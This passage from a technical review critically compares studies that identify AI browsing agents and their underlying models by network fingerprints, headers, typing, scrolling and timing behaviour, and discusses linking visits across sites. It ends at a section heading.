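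Skyvern's TLS code is also less distinctive than it looks. Kang and colleagues call it uniquely identifiable because it lists 17 extensions where the other agents list 16. The final hash matches a code that Fayolle and colleagues recorded only from Skyvern, and their breakdown shows that the extra extension lets a browser resume an earlier session. Without that extension, the code is one they also recorded from a person's Chrome. That Chrome resumed its sessions over QUIC, a newer transport protocol, which produces a different code. A rule that treated the 17-extension code as proof of Skyvern could therefore flag ordinary Chrome users whose networks do not support QUIC.

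### Headers that contradict each other

Headers gave MARK more useful information, mainly because several agents sent combinations that an ordinary browser would not. Each of the first three columns below shows the share of each agent's requests with a given property.

| Agent | Marked as headless Chrome | States a preferred language | Impossible fetch headers | TLS extensions | Usual stream weight |
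|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 99% | 1% | 0% | 16 | 256 |
| Browser Use | 0% | 100% | 100% | 16 | 220 |
| Claude | 100% | 0% | 0% | 16 | 256 |
| Gemini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 16 | 256 |
| OpenAI's agent | 8% | 92% | 41% | 16 | 220 |
| Skyvern | 4% | 96% | 0% | 17 | 110 |

The fetch headers describe why a browser is making a request. When a browser requests an image embedded in a page, for example, the headers show that the request came from within a page. Kang and colleagues counted requests with contradictory headers, such as a request for an embedded image marked as coming from no page. Their rule also counts any page load that isn't marked as started by a user's click. Ordinary sites that redirect visitors by script can also cause such loads, so a site that copied the rule would need to check it against its own human traffic.

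AutoGen's User-Agent header usually named Microsoft Edge, but a newer header that lists the browser's name and version gave headless Chrome. In both studies, OpenAI's agent also sent signature headers that openly identify it.

Chrome has used a number called the stream weight to tell servers how urgently it needs each file. Kang and colleagues treat differences in the third file's weight as signs of different browser builds. But Chrome sets the weight by file type, so the differences may only reflect the order in which the files loaded.

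They also found that almost every page request had its headers in a different order, and attribute this to the agents' reasoning about the task. The browser, the automation software or the logging is a more likely cause, since the model only chooses actions and does not write headers.

### Do Claude and Gemini share infrastructure?

Claude and Gemini matched on almost every network value that MARK recorded. Kang and colleagues suggest that the two have an identical back-end system, which would be surprising for two competing companies. A simpler explanation is that both models were operating browsers that the researchers had started themselves, with similar automation software.

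The companies' documentation supports the simpler explanation. The team used the developer versions of Claude and Gemini. In Anthropic's agent loop, the developer's own application carries out the actions, so the handshake and headers a site records come from the developer's browser. Google also asks developers to set up their own environment for Gemini, and its examples use Playwright, a common browser automation tool. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for developers who use its models.

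AutoGen had the same headless mark, missing language header, number of TLS extensions and usual stream weight as Claude and Gemini. The researchers ran it with an OpenAI model, so its visits had no reason to pass through Anthropic's or Google's systems. This is evidence against the explanation that Claude and Gemini matched because of shared company infrastructure. AutoGen differed in sometimes using an older version of Chrome and in naming Edge, but both depend on how someone sets up the browser. The last part of the TLS code that all three had in common also appears in the other study, on connections from Chrome operated by a person.

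The evidence therefore strongly favours similar automation software. The source addresses could settle the question, because browsers that the researchers started would normally connect from the researchers' own network. A site operator's rule built on these values would recognise headless Chrome under automation, whichever company's model controlled it.

### Why cloud agents stand out

Cloud agents look uniform because a provider typically starts many copies of one prepared machine, whose settings rarely resemble a consumer computer's. Skyvern reported 32 cores and was the only tool in the honeypot data to use Edge. ChatGPT Agent ran Chrome 141, while the researchers' laptops ran Chrome 144. Browser Use's cloud machines varied more, with 2 to 64 cores. However, 98% of their connections had the same TLS code, which no local tool produced.

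In the honeypot study, the browsers of all the local agents and the people reported the laptops' 8 cores, so the core count has an A-score of only about 0.36 for OpenClaw and Claude.

Some products can run either in the cloud or on the user's computer. OpenAI runs its agent in the cloud for people who use ChatGPT on the web or a phone, while the desktop app can also work locally. The app has a built-in browser, and OpenAI offers an extension that works in the user's own Chrome, with its cookies and signed-in accounts. A site that recognises the cloud version by its screen size would not recognise the extension.

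Local agents can still leave traces in the browser's settings. Fayolle and colleagues recorded the state of 13 permissions, such as camera, clipboard and notification access. Browser Use refused most of them by default, while most of the queries failed in ChatGPT Agent and Crawl4AI. Claude's permissions were closer to those in the human visits. This attribute had an A-score above 0.70 for every tool. It may help explain why Fayolle and colleagues could separate local agents that had identical fingerprints in the *FP-Agent* study, which used a standard fingerprinting library.

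Other differences between people and local agents in these data probably have little to do with automation. Half of the human visits used Firefox, but none of the agents used it. The most common screen size was 2560 × 1440 for people and 1920 × 1080 for OpenClaw and Claude, although the people and these agents used the same two laptops. A classifier could use these differences to tell the researchers from the agents, but they would not help on another site.

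The scores for cookie handling have a similar weakness. Claude's value for this attribute means it shared at least one cookie with a human visitor. The researchers could tell because they had labelled the visits, but a site would have no such labels.

### Checking a browser against its own claims

A script can also check whether the browser matches its headers. Crawl4AI's User-Agent header listed an old version of Chrome, but the browser's JavaScript interface showed the real one. Settings advertised as a way to avoid detection often added such mismatches.

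*Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for criminals imitating a victim's browser by comparing the browser named in the User-Agent header with the JavaScript features actually present. The check needed about 6 milliseconds and a kilobyte of data per visitor. In four and a half months of real traffic at a large financial company, it flagged 897 of about 205,000 sessions. About 2% of the flagged sessions were part of an account takeover within 72 hours, almost five times the 0.43% rate for all sessions.

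The model needed retraining after about three months as new browser versions appeared, and rules for recognising agents would presumably go out of date at least as fast. The check also misses a local agent running in the user's ordinary Chrome, because it only finds browsers that misreport what they are, and that browser identifies itself correctly.

### How much each layer contributes

Fayolle and colleagues left out the scrapers, which do not run JavaScript, and kept the remaining 1,370 visits. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 80% of these visits and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times with different random splits.

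| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 0.540 |
| TLS code | 0.415 |
| Both of these | 0.791 |
| Browser attributes and headers | 0.931 |
| All layers | 0.993 |

The IP address and TLS code together identified every cloud agent correctly, so a site could have recognised these agents before sending a page. They could not reliably tell local tools apart, because those tools shared a network and mostly shared an encryption library. Browser attributes resolved nearly all of those cases. The only confusion at that layer was between two modes of Browser Use's cloud service, which run on similar machines. Although the agents could be recognised, some got past every anti-bot measure that the team tried.

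MARK reports the same pattern for the network layers and also includes results for behaviour. Kang and colleagues used a similar classifier, training it on 29 of each visitor's 30 runs and testing it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each run had been tested.

| Visitor | Headers | TLS | Behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.968 | 0.618 | 0.918 | 0.968 |
| Browser Use | 0.812 | 0.818 | 0.721 | 0.967 |
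| Claude | 0.602 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| OpenAI's agent | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.621 | 0.912 |
| Skyvern | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.915 | 0.967 |
| People | 0.952 | 0.691 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.713 | 0.608 | 0.875 | 0.971 |

The paper's averages for headers (0.799) and TLS (0.725) are higher than those above because they include the three crawlers, which the classifier recognised perfectly. The averages above exclude the crawlers from every column because they have no behavioural scores.

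Both teams tested their classifiers on visits from the same set-ups used for training, which makes high scores much easier to reach than on real traffic.

### Early requests and later behaviour

Claude and Gemini could be told apart by their behaviour, but not by the network layers. Gemini typed more than any other agent, and Claude varied least between runs. Skyvern moved the pointer much further than the others, and Browser Use did not move it at all. OpenAI's agent was the hardest to recognise because its sessions differed so much from one another.

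Part of this result may come from the design of the test. Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the delayed-response page in all 30 runs. The classifier's behavioural data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it could have used the missing page to separate these three from the other visitors. It could not do this on a site without a fixed list of pages.

Behavioural evidence also takes time to accumulate. Kang and colleagues repeated the classification using only the first few requests of each visit. Headers were useful almost immediately because every request has them, and TLS features became useful once the browser had opened several connections. Behaviour contributed little at first but then improved faster than either. With all the evidence combined, macro F1, which counts every kind of visitor equally, passed 60% after three requests. That is well above chance, but a site that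 blocked visitors at that point would still make many mistakes.

Accuracy differed most between early and complete data when visitors were identified by the timing of their requests. Over whole visits, features such as the average gap between requests identified every visitor correctly, the only result in the paper that matches the 100% accuracy in its abstract. Over the first few requests, the same features were almost useless because there were too few gaps for a meaningful average. Kang and colleagues also warn that an agent's pace may change with the task, the network or a new version of the model.

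They suggest that a site could put a page with nothing sensitive on it before the content it wants to protect, and decide what to show next once it has seen enough requests. A shop could use its home page for this. This works less well when a visitor arrives at a product page directly from a search engine, because the site has to respond to the first request based on little more than an IP address, a handshake and one set of headers.

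## Recognising an agent from how it types, scrolls and clicks

A site can combine a visitor's typing, scrolling and pointer movements with data from the connection and the browser. Two studies from May 2026 measured how much this behaviour adds. Wang and colleagues tried to tell seven agent products from one another and from people. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 language models through the same harness and tried to identify which one was in control. Both classifiers did well on sessions like those they were trained on, but much worse when the task or the harness changed.

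### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 runs, divided equally among three tasks. The first was to book a flight by filling in a long form with text boxes, a date picker and drop-down menus. The second was to search a shop for keyboards, filter them by price and put the first three in the basket. The third was to read a forum discussion and post a summary. Every agent completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, although Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight.

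Each run had its own copy of the site at a random address, so the team knew which visitor had produced each recording. The local agents ran on a MacBook, a Windows laptop and a Linux desktop, except where an agent didn't support one of them. The 56 undergraduates used their own computers and did each task three times. That would give 504 sessions, but the paper reports 546.

The team turned the recordings into 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. There are so many browser features because each possible value of an attribute, such as each time zone, became a separate yes-or-no feature. The behavioural features include how long keys stay down, how far each scroll goes and how sharply the pointer's path curves. The researchers then trained XGBoost, a classifier that builds many small decision trees one after another, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They call the system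 FP-Agent.

| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser attributes | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The test sessions came from the same tasks and machines as the training sessions. Including the students raised the browser score slightly because they used their own computers and none shared a fingerprint with an agent. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could still share fingerprints in practice, and this could easily happen with local agents.

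### Why browser attributes did worse than in the honeypot study

The errors came mainly from the fingerprint that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude shared on the MacBook. Atlas ran only on the MacBook, so all 1,000 of its runs had this fingerprint, compared with half of Claude's and only some of Browser Use's. The classifier therefore labelled every run with this fingerprint as Atlas. Browser Use and Claude also shared a fingerprint on Windows.

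Suppose Browser Use made a third of its runs on each computer. A classifier that labels every shared Mac fingerprint as Atlas and every shared Windows fingerprint as Claude, and makes no other mistakes, would then have an average F1 of about 0.82 across the seven agents. The measured score was 0.80, so by this rough calculation the shared fingerprints account for almost all of the errors. The score also depends on how many runs the researchers made on each machine. If Atlas had made only 300 runs, the best label for the shared Mac fingerprint would have been Claude.

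Fayolle and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.931 even though their local agents also shared two laptops. Their score was probably higher because they collected permission states and headers, and included several cloud products that are easy to recognise. Browser attributes can therefore distinguish local agents on the same computer if the site reads attributes that the product changes as well as those that describe the machine.

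### Typing

When the classifier had both browser and behavioural data, the most useful single feature was whether a visitor pasted text. The agents entered text in several ways. The table gives the average gap between key presses and the average time each key stayed down, in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How text enters a field | Gap | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Keyboard shortcut for pasting | – | 66.6 |
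| Atlas | Paste event created by software | – | – |
| Comet | Paste event created by software | – | 3.0 |
| Claude for Chrome | Sets the field directly, or types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | Key presses | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Inserts all but the last 20 characters, then key presses | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Students | Key presses | 120.4 | 97.5 |

The students typed much more slowly and much less regularly than any of the agents. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. Regularity is especially useful for recognising Manus, because it held keys for an average of 53 milliseconds, which is not far from a fast human typist's average, but its hold times hardly varied.

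The typing times a web page records can differ from those set in an agent's code. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each one for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded a gap of 5.3 milliseconds and a hold of 10.2 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the browser queues key events while it redraws the page, then processes several in a burst. If so, a slower computer or a more complicated page could change an agent's typing pattern even if its code stayed the same.

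In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Only Claude changed its method. Of the other agents, those that normally pasted continued to do so, which suggests that their harnesses gave the model no other way to enter text, or that the model did not follow the instruction.

ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, but the agent still pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V. Browser Use cleared each text box before filling it, which created an extra "change" event, the signal a browser generates when a field's value changes. In the flight form, it produced about twice as many of these events as the other agents.

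Deleting text did not separate people from agents. Deletions made up 2% of Skyvern's key presses and 7% of Manus's, and the students' rates were similar. Skyvern repeatedly typed something, deleted it all and typed a similar version, possibly because it was trying alternatives from the model. Manus pressed delete before filling a field.

### Scrolling and pointing

All seven agents moved down the page in jumps, while the students scrolled more smoothly. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the element they needed. Their scrolls took no measurable time and repeatedly covered the same distances. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent each made a series of shorter jumps, as if they were inspecting one part of the page at a time. Browser Use scrolled in both ways.

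Wang and colleagues link the direct jumps to agents that read page code and the short ones to agents that read screenshots. This is plausible, but scrolling is weak evidence of how an agent reads a page. Skyvern relies heavily on screenshots, and its jumps probably come from Playwright, which can scroll an element into view automatically, so the model may never have issued a scroll command.

In a more direct test, Kang and colleagues used a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read a structured version of the page, which may have listed the button before it was visible. Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's agent and Skyvern, which rely mainly on screenshots, did not click it.

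The students' scrolls lasted longer than those of most agents. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, whose scrolls were on average longer than the students' in both time and distance. The students' scroll durations still varied the most, so a rule based on variation would be safer than one based on averages.

Pointer movement separated agents from people most clearly, because the students left continuous trails and the agents moved the pointer only to click. The range of angles in the pointer's path was the second most useful feature in the combined classifier. This feature would help less on a site where many visitors navigate by keyboard or use phones, since a touchscreen has no pointer.

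### Two accounts of the same agents

Kang and colleagues report that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agent move the pointer from one click to the next and enter text one character at a time. This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who saw Claude and ChatGPT Agent jump to their targets and fill fields without typing.

The two teams may disagree about the pointer only because they measured its movement differently. Kang and colleagues added up the distances between recorded pointer positions, which cannot show whether the movement was continuous. If an agent clicks one button and then another 150 pixels away, the total is 150 pixels whether the pointer slides straight there or jumps.

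The studies do disagree about typing, and for Claude the most likely reason is that the teams tested different products. Wang and colleagues used the Chrome extension, while Kang and colleagues used Anthropic's developer interface with an application that apparently entered text through key presses.

The results are harder to explain for OpenAI's agent, which pasted text in one study and produced about 40 to 70 key presses in the other. OpenAI can update its cloud product at any time, so it may have changed the agent between the experiments. Wang and colleagues saw the agent's browser fingerprint change during their tests.

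Both teams found that most of Skyvern's text arrived without key presses, but they differ on short entries. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, an email address of up to 20 characters would have been typed in full. Kang and colleagues recorded almost no key presses on pages that asked for an email address, so they may have used a different version or setting. Their evidence on Skyvern's pointer is unreliable, because the pointer travels much further than the other agents' pointers in one set of results and the least in another.

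A behavioural fingerprint therefore describes only a particular version of a product.

### New tasks and short visits

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third to see how much the results depended on the task.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
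| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |

With behaviour alone, F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Each task involves different actions, and the same agent can leave quite different traces in each. Claude, for example, pressed keys to write its forum reply but not to fill in the flight form. A classifier trained on the forum and the shop would also have had no examples resembling the flight form's many text boxes.

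The combined scores stayed high because browser attributes were enough to recognise ChatGPT Agent, Manus, Comet, Skyvern and the students, so behaviour was needed mainly to separate Atlas, Browser Use and Claude. But these scores are probably too high for a real site. The agents and students used the same computers for all three tasks, so the classifier had already been trained on their browser fingerprints. The researchers did not test it on new users with new computers, which a real site would have.

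FP-Agent was also not tested on an agent missing from its training data. It always labels a visitor as one of the seven products or a person, so it would mislabel an eighth agent. It might still label that agent as one of the products rather than a person, since all seven agents differed clearly from the students.

Classifying agents by behaviour took time here too. Wang and colleagues repeated the classification using the first 5 seconds after the visitor's first action, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. The score from behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes. Most agents had finished the task by then, so a site relying on behaviour alone would often reach its best decision too late to act on it. With browser attributes included, the score levelled off after about one minute.

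### A comparison with Cloudflare

The researchers also turned on the AI bot controls in the free plan of Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and sent all seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. It also stopped some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent still completed their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because the agent identified itself.

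FP-Agent detected all seven, but it had a large advantage because it was trained on hundreds of labelled runs by each agent on the same site. Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites without blocking human visitors, and the free ones also rely heavily on lists of known bots. A site owner on the free plan would have admitted six of the seven agents without knowing it. Wang and colleagues did not test the paid products.

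### Which of 14 models is in control?

FP-Agent recognises products, each of which combines a model with a harness. To isolate the model's effect, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models through the same harness, Midscene.js, which sends screenshots to the model and carries out its actions with Playwright. Each session used a new browser with the same window size and was limited to five minutes and 40 rounds of planning. Nine models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the other five, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models, ran on outside servers.

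The models worked on two live websites. They used Wikipedia to answer questions from two existing test sets, 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES, and searched Amazon for products described in two others, WebShop and DeepShop. Each model attempted all 1,050 tasks once, for a total of 14,700 sessions. The researchers used half the sessions for training, a quarter to choose classifier settings and a quarter for testing.

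A script on each page logged clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes, but not pointer movements. The team calculated 41 features from each log, including the average time between actions, how widely the clicks were spread across the screen, and whether the agent slowed down in the second half of the session. XGBoost performed best overall of the five kinds of classifier they tried.

| Task set | Website | Macro F1 | Hardest model | Easiest model |
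|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 0.79 | Qwen3.5-9B, 0.64 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.96 |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.75 | Gemini-3-Flash, 0.53 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.97 |
| WebShop | Amazon | 0.74 | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.45 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.93 |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.73 | Gemma-4-26B, 0.58 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.88 |

The score of "up to 96%" in the paper's abstract is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks, though the introduction incorrectly describes it as a macro F1 across all 14 models. The scores for the whole group are 0.73 to 0.79, which is still about ten times what guessing would achieve. Individual scores are less certain because each comes from at most 75 test sessions per model, and only 38 for DeepShop.

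Closely related models caused only a small part of the confusion. When the researchers asked the classifier to name only the model's family, such as Qwen3.5 or Gemma-4, the average score rose by one to three percentage points. Capable models were neither easier nor harder to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. UI-TARS-1.5-7B finished only 10 of its 75 questions, and the way it got stuck may have been distinctive.

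The most informative features measured timing, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. Some models ran locally and others on company servers, so the classifier may have been partly recognising the computers that ran them.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested part of this possibility by running three models with two different inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its output. A classifier trained on agents running on one engine scored 0.83 to 0.84 on agents running on the other, where chance is about 0.33. Using only the agents' actions, without timing, it scored about 0.70 to 0.73. The choice of engine therefore matters fairly little, and the models differ in their actions. But the researchers did not vary the type of hardware or its location, so a model that moved to a faster data centre might become harder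 to recognise. When they added random delays between actions, the classifier's accuracy fell until they retrained it.

### More candidates, unknown models and short sessions

Distinguishing 14 models is harder than distinguishing two, and many more than 14 might visit a real site. The researchers trained new classifiers to distinguish between increasing numbers of models.

| Candidate models | Macro F1, 2WikiMultiHop | Macro F1, WebShop | Chance |
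|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The score was still falling at 14 models, though more slowly than at first. Training the largest classifier took only about three seconds, so most of the work in adding a model is collecting sessions from it. About a third of the training sessions were enough to get close to the best score.

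A site will also get visits from agents running on models its classifier wasn't trained on. To simulate this, the researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could separate that model's sessions from those of the other 13. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier rates a session from the unknown model as less familiar than one from a known model. Chance is 0.5. Most models scored above 0.60, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop.

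Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it. When Seed-2.0-Lite was left out of training, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unknown on three of the four task sets. On WebShop the AUROC was 0.38, so its sessions were usually rated as more familiar than those of models in the training set. A site would tend to mistake it for another model with some confidence. High accuracy on known models therefore does not predict how a classifier will handle a new release.

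Identifying an agent early in a session was also difficult. The table shows the results, averaged over the four task sets, when the classifier had only the first part of each session.

| Events seen | Macro F1 | Models with an F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 of 14 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 of 14 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13 of 14 |
| Whole session | 0.75 | 13.8 of 14 |

A single key press can count as an event, so an agent that types a long search query may produce dozens of events after only one or two decisions. This may be why the score after 20 events, 0.29, was hardly different from the score after 10. A site could identify most of these models during a long research or shopping session, but not from a visit of a few clicks.

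### What changes when the harness changes

Lugoloobi and colleagues found the most important limit when they ran six of the models through a second harness, Browser Use. Random guessing among the six would be right about 17% of the time.

| Trained on | Wikipedia: Midscene | Wikipedia: Browser Use | Amazon: Midscene | Amazon: Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
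| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The classifier scored about 0.80 when it was trained and tested on the same harness. When it was trained on one harness and tested on the other, it did no better than guessing, even though the models and tasks were the same. Its score on Wikipedia fell to 0.10, which could happen if it assigned most sessions to only one or two of the six models. Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

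The failure makes sense because the harness shapes the model's input, the actions it can take and their timing, so the classifier learns how a model behaves inside a particular harness. The website also matters, since a classifier trained on Wikipedia did poorly on Amazon and vice versa.

A site that labels a visitor "GPT-5.4" has therefore found that the session resembles earlier recordings of GPT-5.4 in a harness the site has recorded. If the visitor uses an unfamiliar harness, the label means almost nothing, and the classifier may give no warning. Mixed training solves this only for harnesses the site has already recorded. Because the experiment included every model in both harnesses, it did not test whether a classifier could recognise GPT-5.4 in Browser Use after seeing GPT-5.4 only in Midscene and other models in both. If it could not, a site would need recordings of every combination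 of model and harness, and new ones after each major update.

One possible solution is to identify the harness first and then use a classifier trained for it. FP-Agent's results suggest that the first step is feasible for familiar products, because habits such as Skyvern's 20-character rule come from the harness. Neither team tested the two steps together. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a decoy service for agents that attack computer systems, with some features designed to reveal the model and others to reveal the harness. This method is active because the service sets requirements that the agent has to respond to, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues only observed agents.

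The harness also affects which behaviour is most informative. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identified models in coding agents under two harnesses, OpenCode and OpenHands. The agents' written responses provided a larger share of the evidence under OpenCode than under OpenHands, and repeated tests within each harness gave similar shares. A website usually has less evidence to use, because a browsing agent sends its explanations to the user and only its actions reach the page.

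## Linking an agent's visits across sites

A site that recognises an agent must still link its visits to determine whether the same agent, working for the same person, has visited before or has been to other sites. Researchers have developed ways to link visits from a person's browser even when its fingerprint changes, and these should also work on many local agents. They are much less suited to cloud agents, because many users share a handful of fingerprints.

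### Matching a fingerprint that changes

Most fingerprints soon change, so an observer can't rely on seeing the same one again. *FP-STALKER* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) measured this with an extension that volunteers installed in Chrome or Firefox. Every four hours, the extension sent the researchers the browser's fingerprint and an identifier for that browser. Over two years they collected 98,598 usable fingerprints from 1,905 browsers. Half of the browsers had a new fingerprint in less than five days, and 80% in less than ten.

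Some changes to a browser's fingerprint happen automatically, such as when the browser updates, while others happen because the user travels, plugs in a monitor or changes a setting. In a typical browser, the User-Agent header stayed the same for about 40 days, the time zone for 206 and the canvas drawing for 290, while the language list never changed.

The researchers' more accurate linking method compares each new fingerprint with the last two from every known browser. It first discards candidates that are almost certainly different browsers, such as those with a different operating system or a newer browser version than the visitor's. If the new fingerprint exactly matches those of only one remaining browser, the method links them. Otherwise, a random forest estimates the probability that the new fingerprint and each candidate come from the same browser. The method links the visitor to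 a browser only if that browser stands out with a probability of at least 0.994, and otherwise treats the visitor as new.

The number of changed attributes was the most important feature in the random forest, followed by the language list. The language list has fairly low entropy, but it changes so rarely that a difference usually means a different browser. The best attributes for linking visits are therefore not always the ones that make a browser unique.

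*FP-STALKER* could follow a browser for 54 days on average, about five weeks longer than the closest earlier method, and it followed 26% of browsers for more than 100 days. But the volunteers had heard about the extension mostly through technology sites, and 99% of their fingerprints belonged to only one browser, so these browsers were unusually easy to tell apart.

### Why links fail in larger populations

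Li and Cao (2020), in *Who Touched My Browser Fingerprint?*, tested a leading linking tool on a large real-world dataset and found it inaccurate and slow. Linking is difficult mainly because the number of possible mistakes grows much faster than the number of browsers.

A 2021 method by Andriamilanto and colleagues compares 262 attributes to judge whether two fingerprints come from the same browser. It is wrong for 0.61% of pairs, both when the browser is the same and when it is different. Among 25,000 browsers, which form about 312 million pairs, that error rate would produce nearly 2 million false matches, against at most 25,000 true ones. Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, put the ratio at 78 false matches for every true one, which gives an F1 of only 0.025. They point out that the method could still be useful to a tracker that had already narrowed the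 candidates down to a few dozen.

### Browsing habits as an identifier

A tracker could narrow the candidates by looking at which sites people visit, because most people keep returning to the same sites, and those sites differ from person to person. Crichton and colleagues tested this using data from an Internet Explorer security toolbar with about 150,000 daily users in Japan. For each user and day, they counted visits to the 10,000 most popular sites, giving less weight to sites that many people visit. They trained a neural network on browsing up to 1 October 2020, then used it to identify users from single days of later browsing. This simulates a tracker that has lost its identifier for a user, for example because the user deleted a cookie.

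Among 150,000 users, the network had an F1 of about 0.4. Even when it did not pick the right person, it usually narrowed the candidates. It could rule out 95% of users on average, and for over 55% of the days it left fewer than ten. The first five page requests, which take a person between 15 seconds and a minute, were enough to rule out most users.

Habits also change slowly. In a test with 25,000 regular users, F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.34 as the gap between the training and test data grew from zero to 540 days. By comparison, an IP address in the United States lasts 19 days on average. Combining the predictions for 50 days of later browsing raised F1 to 0.82, and most of the improvement came within the first ten days. People were easier to identify if they often returned to niche sites, and harder if they visited many different sites or mostly popular ones.

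These results assume a tracker that can see most of a person's browsing. They also come from one desktop browser, probably used mainly at work, and every user in the test data had appeared in the training data. A tracker that sees less could still learn a lot. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) analysed the browsing of 2,148 people in Germany and found that almost all had a unique list of four most-visited domains. With data from only the 100 most popular domains, 82% still had a unique top five. But a person's list may change from month to month, so these figures don't show how reliably a tracker could link their visits over time.

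Crichton and colleagues estimate that combining browsing habits with Andriamilanto's method would give an F1 of 0.87 among 100,000 users. They had no browser fingerprints for the toolbar's users, so they combined the two studies' results by assuming that habits and devices are independent. The estimate is a reasonable guide to what a well-placed tracker might achieve, but nobody has measured it directly.

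This method suits agents less well than people. The tracker needs a group of visits that are already linked, usually by a shared cookie or IP address. A cloud agent that starts each task without cookies, from an IP address shared with other customers, may leave only a few linked visits. The choice of sites may also depend more on the model than on the user. If thousands of people ask the same agent to find a kettle, it may visit the same shops for many of them.

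*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) separates a user's lasting preferences from the short-term context that shapes a single session. A one-off errand mostly reflects short-term context. A weekly grocery order would show more of the user's lasting preferences, but it is unclear how many of them can still be detected when an agent does the browsing.

### Cloud agents share a few fingerprints

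A cloud agent's fingerprint describes the provider's machine, so it usually identifies the product and not the customer. Wang and colleagues report how many different fingerprints each visitor type produced and their normalised entropy, which measures how evenly they were distributed. They appear to divide the entropy by the maximum for that number of fingerprints, since Claude's two equally common fingerprints have a normalised entropy of 1. Multiplying the normalised entropy by that maximum gives the entropy in bits.

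| Visitor | Different fingerprints | Share with the most common one | Normalised entropy | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 | 64.3% | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Manus | 5 | 96.6% | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 56 students | 57 | 12.5% | 0.95 | 5.5 |

ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint provides 0.51 × log₂ 7 ≈ 1.4 bits. Wang and colleagues put the number of paying users at 50 million, and singling out one of them would take log₂ 50,000,000 ≈ 25.6 bits, about 24 more than the fingerprint provides. Even if each of the seven fingerprints belonged to a fixed group of customers, 1.4 bits would leave roughly 19 million candidates. The students' fingerprints, by contrast, provided 5.5 of the 5.8 bits needed to tell 56 people apart.

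The true figure for ChatGPT Agent could be much lower than 1.4 bits. What matters for tracking is the information that a fingerprint F gives about which user U is present:

I(F; U) = H(F) − H(F | U).

The last term, H(F | U), is the variation within a single user's visits. All the runs came from one research team, so the measured 1.4 bits may all be this variation, caused for example by updates to the agent's software. If every user's visits show the same mix of fingerprints, H(F) equals H(F | U) and the fingerprint carries no information about the user.

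The estimate could also be too low. If OpenAI set the browser's language or time zone to match each customer's, those values would stay the same throughout one team's runs and add nothing to the measured entropy, even though they would distinguish a customer in Lyon from one in Texas. Testing this would require runs from many accounts in different countries. The figure of 50 million is uncertain because it counts paying users, many of whom may never use the agent. But singling out one user in a million would still take 19.9 bits.

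### Local agents carry their user's fingerprint

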